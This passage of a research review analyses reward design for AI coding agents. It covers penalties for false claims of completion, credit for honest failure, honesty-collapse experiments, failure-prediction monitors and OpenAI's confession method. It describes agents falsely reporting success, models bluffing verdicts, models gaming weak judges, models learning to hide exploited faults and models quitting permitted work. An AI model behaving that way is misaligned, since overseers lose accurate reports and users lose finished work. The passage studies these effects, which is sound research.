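In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, tests that reject correct work may have done more harm than tests that accept wrong work. When they replaced or repaired tasks whose tests were too strict, the trained model's scores rose by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The new tests for catching wrong work made no detectable difference with the same model and the same number of tasks and runs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because replacing tasks changes more than the reward, and the new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives.

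They also measured the harm directly on 20 tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved. When they removed the overly strict requirements from the tests, 30% of the attempts that had received no reward passed. If those attempts were correct, training had been discouraging finished work and the decision to submit it.

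## Penalties for false claims and credit for honest failure

Under the rewards described so far, an agent risks nothing by falsely claiming success. If the check rejects the claim, the agent gets 0, the same as if it had admitted that the work wasn't done. Developers could instead penalize rejected claims, reward honest reports of failure, or both.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an accepted claim of success still earns 1, a rejected claim costs *L*, and an honest report of failure pays *h*. The check accepts unfinished work with probability *f*, so claiming success on unfinished work is worth

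*f* − (1 − *f*)*L*

Reporting failure is worth more than this if

*L* > (*f* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

| *f* | *L* must exceed, if *h* = 0 | *L* must exceed, if *h* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 15 |
| 1 | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough |

When *f* is 1, the check accepts every false claim, so the agent is never penalized. This is the case for the doccmd shortcut under the original tests. A reward above 1 for an honest report of failure would make honesty the better choice, but it would also reward reporting failure more than finishing the task.

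With the earlier check, a penalty of about 0.28 would steer the agent away only from the kinds of unfinished work that fail. It would never apply to a kind that always passes, even though it seems large enough for the check's average *f* of 0.22.

A penalty also gives the agent more reason to finish. It increases the difference in value between a true claim and a false one from *a* − *f* to (1 + *L*)(*a* − *f*), where *a* is the chance that the check accepts finished work. With *a* = 0.95, *f* = 0.8 and *L* = 4, the difference grows from 0.15 to 0.75. In the earlier example, which used the same *a* and *f* without a penalty, stopping was the better choice. With the penalty, continuing is worth 0.275 more than making a false claim.

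This has the same effect as keeping rewards of 1 and 0 and counting further work a fifth as heavily against the agent. If the agent cannot report failure, as in Liu and colleagues' set-up, the penalty has no other effect.

If the model can report failure, a penalty for false claims lets it learn from tasks it never solves. Suppose the check rejects all eight attempts in a group, five of which end in a false claim of success and three in an honest report of failure. Without a penalty, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of *L* = 4 for false claims and a credit of *h* = 0 for honest reports, the mean reward is −2.5, so each honest attempt gets an advantage of +2.5 and each false claim −1.5. Training then favours honest reports, but it also favours everything else the model did in those three attempts, including giving up when it did.

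### What the penalty and the credit cost

The check rejects some finished work, so some true claims are penalized too. With *a* = 0.95 and *L* = 4, a true claim is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, compared with 0.95 without the penalty. If *a* is below 0.8 and *L* is still 4, a true claim is worth less than 0, and an agent that has finished the task does better by reporting failure. In the moto task whose hidden tests also cover a function not mentioned in the issue, the agent would have lost 4 for claiming success on each of the 30 attempts that made only the requested change.

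Credit for honest failure has a different cost. An agent with unfinished work can report failure now and get *h*, or keep working at a cost of *c*. If it keeps working, it finishes with probability *p* and otherwise reports failure then. Continuing is worth more if

0.75*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *c* > *h*

which simplifies to *h* < 0.75 − *c*/*p*. With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, continuing is better only while *h* is below 0.55. On a harder task, where further work succeeds one time in five, the limit is 0.25. Generous credit for honesty therefore teaches the agent to quit.

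If *p* is below about 13%, quitting is the better choice even when an honest report earns no reward. Quitting is sensible if the task is impossible. But early in training, *p* may be low only because the agent hasn't learned the task yet, and it won't learn if it stops trying.

### Paying for a claim that no test can confirm

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models with rewards that create a similar choice. In one task, a model reads a Python function and judges whether it is correct. If the model answers BUGGY, it has to give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a checker runs the function to confirm it. No test can confirm CORRECT, because passing tests doesn't prove that a function has no faults. The reward is *b* for answering CORRECT, whether or not it is true, *r* for a counterexample that works, and nothing for one that doesn't.

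On a buggy function, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns *b*. A counterexample earns *r* with probability *p*, which in this experiment is the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts before reinforcement learning. GRPO favours the answer with the higher average reward, so Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would keep giving the honest verdict if

*pr*/*b* > 1

For one of their code models, *p* was 0.735 and *b* was 0.3, so *r* had to exceed about 0.41.

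They tested this in seven combinations of model and task. Most runs used logic puzzles, in which a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. The model earns 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. If it answers "underivable", it has to list everything that does follow from the facts and rules, and it earns *r* only if the checker accepts the list.

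The control replaces the checker with a random reward. It gives *r* for "underivable" with a fixed probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the list is right. The two rewards have the same average at the start, but only the checker's average rises as the model improves. The table shows the share of underivable puzzles that the model called underivable at the end of training on the easier puzzles.

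| *pr*/*b* | Honest verdicts with the checker | Honest verdicts with random pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

No run above the threshold ended in collapse in any of the seven combinations. Bottman and Oblomkov define collapse as 20% honest verdicts or fewer. Some runs just below the threshold recovered, but only with the checker. At a ratio of 0.95, honest verdicts fell to 6% in one run before rising again. Meanwhile, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1.

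They call this a race because, below the threshold, training makes honest attempts rarer while the remaining ones can improve. The model recovers if its success rate rises far enough before honest attempts disappear. With random rewards, a correct list is rewarded no more than a wrong one, so training doesn't reinforce the improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the nine runs with the checker kept the honest verdict, while all nine with random rewards collapsed.

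Before some of their runs had finished, Bottman and Oblomkov also recorded predictions for harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. They gave each run with the checker a 4–13% chance of recovering and predicted that every run with random rewards would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker recovered, though they ended with 20–47% honest verdicts. All three runs with random rewards ended with 0.2% or less.

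The collapsed models could apparently still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. A simple classifier, fitted to internal activations before reinforcement learning, still separated them afterward with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Training had changed the models' reports much more than their internal representations.

### When paying more for honesty backfires

The simple threshold leaves out the functions that really are correct. On those, CORRECT is the right answer, and training reinforces it. Some of that push carries over to buggy functions, where the same answer is a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for this effect:

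*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*

Here *p̃* is the success rate on functions for which the model still gives both answers, and *κ* measures the push from the correct functions. This push fades as the model comes to answer CORRECT consistently for them. A run just above the basic threshold can therefore get worse at first. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that one code model called buggy fell from 66% to 0%, then rose to 39% by the end of training.

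Training only on buggy functions removed the dip. But after 30 steps, the model called every correct function buggy as well.

If admitting failure earns too much reward, the model starts calling correct work incorrect. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct after training, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct.

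A related effect could occur in agent training. An agent earns reward for ending with "done" on tasks it finishes, which could make it more likely to say "done" on tasks it hasn't finished. Likewise, a large reward for reporting failure could lead it to report failure on finished work. Nobody has measured how strong either effect is in agents.

Another of their tests uses payoffs closer to those with *L* and *h*. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems and got 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for a wrong one. Before training, about 70% of its answers were right. At that accuracy, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" as long as *L* is below about 2.3. When *L* was roughly 3, slightly above that threshold, the model kept answering. When *L* was roughly 9, it ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems, although it could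 have solved most of them.

### Paying generously first

Since a model can survive a lower ratio once its success rate has risen, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with generous pay for the honest verdict and then cutting it:

1. Train with the checker at a ratio above 1.
2. Measure the model's new success rate.
3. Cut the pay once the new success rate keeps the ratio above 1 at the lower pay.

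On the easier puzzles, they trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate. In every later evaluation, 89–99% of the model's verdicts were honest. For models trained at 0.95 from the start, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

The benefit was larger on the harder puzzles, where the generous phase rewarded only answers that the checker could confirm. After the reward was cut, three runs stayed at 67% or more and ended at 78–82%, while three runs at the same reduced reward without the generous phase ended at 20–47%. All three of the better runs started from the same generously trained model, so they don't show how reliably the first phase works.

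For honest failure reports, this suggests lowering *h* as the agent gets better at the task. But unlike *r*, the agent can earn *h* without succeeding at anything, so a high *h* early in training could keep it from making the attempts it needs to improve. The part of the schedule that applies most directly is rewarding real work generously at first and adding large penalties only once the agent succeeds often enough for claiming success to be worth the risk.

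### From "this program is correct" to "the task is done"

Both statements are easy to make but hard to confirm. A test suite can show that a patch is broken, but not that nothing is missing. The reward *b* for a bluff corresponds to *f*, the average reward for a false claim of completion when there is no penalty.

An agent that couldn't finish a task could submit the equivalent of a counterexample, a test that its own patch fails, and a program could confirm the failure. Developers could then give *h* only for reports that come with such evidence. An unconditional *h* rewards a statement that nobody has checked, just as *b* does. A failing test still wouldn't prove that the agent had tried to fix the fault.

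These experiments differ from agent training in several ways. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and gave a single answer about a function or puzzle they hadn't written. An agent reports on its own work after dozens of actions, and can go back and improve it. A bluff in these experiments earned *b* every time, while most completion checks reject some false claims.

The exact threshold is less certain than the general pattern. Each code result comes from one run, and at a ratio of 1.25 both code models were still recovering when training ended. Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They calculate that standard GRPO, which does divide, would lower the threshold on the easier puzzles from *r* ≈ 1.3*b* to *r* = *b*.

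### Penalties for stopping early or acting badly

Agent training offers less direct evidence, because the available experiments penalised something other than a false claim of completion. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, trained agents that operate a phone through screenshots. They wanted to stop agents from giving up early on hard tasks, so they made the reward for a failed attempt depend on its length:

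reward for failure = −*β* × (1 − number of steps ÷ maximum number of steps)

Attempts could last up to 25 steps, and the largest possible penalty was *β*. An attempt that failed after 5 steps lost 80% of *β*, while one that failed after 20 steps lost 20%. Successful attempts earned more if they were shorter.

The agent can declare success or failure when it stops, but the penalty is the same either way. An honest report of failure after 5 steps therefore gets four times the penalty of a false claim of success after 20. An agent that can't do the task minimizes its penalty by tapping around until it reaches the step limit. Whether the penalty applies also depends on a judge model that sees only the last few screenshots. If the judge accepts unfinished work, an agent that stops early gets the efficiency bonus instead.

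Shi and colleagues compared their full reward with a plain reward of 1 or 0.

| Success on AndroidWorld tasks | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Trained with the plain reward | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| Trained with the full reward | 30.0% | 44.8% |

The full reward clearly did better, but the comparison changed both the early-exit penalty and the bonus for short successes at once. Shi and colleagues mainly credit the bonus, which lets the model learn from groups where every attempt succeeds. They also discard groups where every attempt fails, so the penalty has no effect on tasks the agent never solves, where giving up is probably most common. They don't report how often agents stopped early under either reward.

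Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found that penalizing errors without rewarding success can make training fail. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. One version of the reward subtracted points for steps that caused errors but gave none for completing a proof. In all three runs, the success rate fell to about zero. The easiest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

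Adding credit for progress towards the proof didn't reliably prevent collapse. Of three runs that combined this credit with the penalty, two collapsed and one reached perfect success. Rewards without any penalty worked in every run.

A penalty on false claims has the same problem. If an agent loses *L* for a rejected claim but gains nothing for an accepted one, its best policy is to report failure immediately. The reward for finished work has to be large enough to make trying worthwhile.

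Penalties can work well when the agent is also rewarded for success. Li and Shi trained a small model on command-line tasks and penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agent took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of 4, so the penalty didn't make it passive. Its success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% without the penalty, but this difference was well within the variation between runs. The model solved too few tasks either way to show whether the penalty would make a more capable agent cautious.

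They advise penalising specific bad actions that a program can recognise, and never a lack of progress. A false claim of success is a specific action, but a program can recognise it only by checking whether the work is finished. Shi and colleagues' early-exit penalty does the opposite of this advice, because it punishes the agent for steps it didn't take.

Training an agent to check its work more often may not be enough to make it finish the task. In a bug-fixing experiment, Li and Shi rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for running tests and making edits, and penalised it for editing without testing. By the end, the model ran tests about 8 times per attempt in one training run and 13 in another, but it still solved essentially none of the tasks. An agent trained this way could look thorough in a transcript without having completed the task.

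They also tried using a judge model to decide when to apply a penalty. On airline customer-service tasks, a small model judging its own attempts predicted failure much better than fixed rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 compared with 0.23. When the same judgments became part of the reward, the agent's success fell to zero. A judge that is good enough to flag suspicious claims for review may therefore be too unreliable to penalise them in training. (All of these results come from a single project, in which, according to the paper, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text under the researchers' direction.)

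### Letting a monitor decide when to give up

Developers can have another model stop attempts that look hopeless, instead of rewarding agents for admitting failure. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to do this for coding agents, using records of past attempts labelled by whether the final patch passed the tests. The agents themselves were not changed. The monitor runs after step 5 and every third step from then on. It predicts the risk of failure from the agent's three most recent actions and ends the attempt if the risk is too high. The researchers set the cut-off so that the monitor would have stopped at most 5% of the successful attempts in a calibration set.

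| Benchmark and agent | Successful attempts kept | Failing attempts stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The third row looks good on cost, but the monitor stopped about 40 attempts that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed. The agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144. The cost per solved task still fell, because ending those attempts saved even more money than it lost in solutions. Liang and colleagues show that a monitor lowers this cost if

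*g* > *m* + *r*

where *g* is the share of the agent's running cost that it saves, *m* is its own cost as a share of the same total, and *r* is the share of successful attempts that it stops. A developer who wants as many tasks solved as possible would need a much stricter standard.

Larger judge models weren't a cheap solution. Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting failure, with an AUROC of 0.747 on Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts at SWE-bench Verified. Stopping attempts saved 16.0% of the running cost, but the monitoring cost 44.9%.

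These results are a reason not to set *h* high. The main version of the small monitor had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62 when comparing attempts that had already cost similar amounts, so it was only somewhat better than chance. An agent knows more about its attempt than a monitor that reads three steps, but if it is no better at predicting failure, credit for quitting will also lead it to abandon many attempts that would have succeeded. The monitor also learned from test results, so it treats unfinished work that passes the tests as a success.

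### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for honest reporting without affecting the reward for its answer. After answering, the model receives a prompt for a confession, in which it must list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.

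Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare rewarding a model for reporting its own misbehavior to an "anonymous tip line". The model can collect this reward and still keep whatever it earned by misbehaving.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels each sentence with the required number, which amounts to a small false claim of completion, because the first sentence, labelled 12, has only 11 words. In its confession, the model admits that it tried to alternate the lengths but failed.

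OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't admit it was 4.4%. The share of misbehaviour that went unreported is a different figure, which depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

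Another experiment tested whether a model would learn to deceive the confession judge. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. As training went on, the weak judge rated the answers more highly, while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI attributes this to the fact that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will believe.

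This is encouraging, because Advani found that judges often accepted confident reports of success. A confession judge doesn't have to be perfect if honesty is the easiest way to satisfy it. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computation, so the result may not hold under longer training.

Confessions don't change the decision to stop early, because *a*, *f*, *p* and *c* in the stopping inequality all stay the same. An agent can submit unfinished work, claim success, collect the reward and then earn a second reward for admitting the claim was false. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

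Developers could find weak tests by looking for tasks on which the agent passes and then confesses that work is missing. If they took away the reward for each attempt the agent confessed to, confessing could reduce its reward by up to 1, giving it a reason not to confess. Repairing the tests for future attempts would avoid penalising the confession directly, though an agent that understood that its confessions led to the repairs might still learn to hide the faults it exploits.

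An agent also can't confess a failure it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as unclear instructions or a mistake the model didn't know it had made. The coding agents in *RUIBench* usually claimed success without looking at the scene again. Asking them for a confession would help only if they then checked the result.
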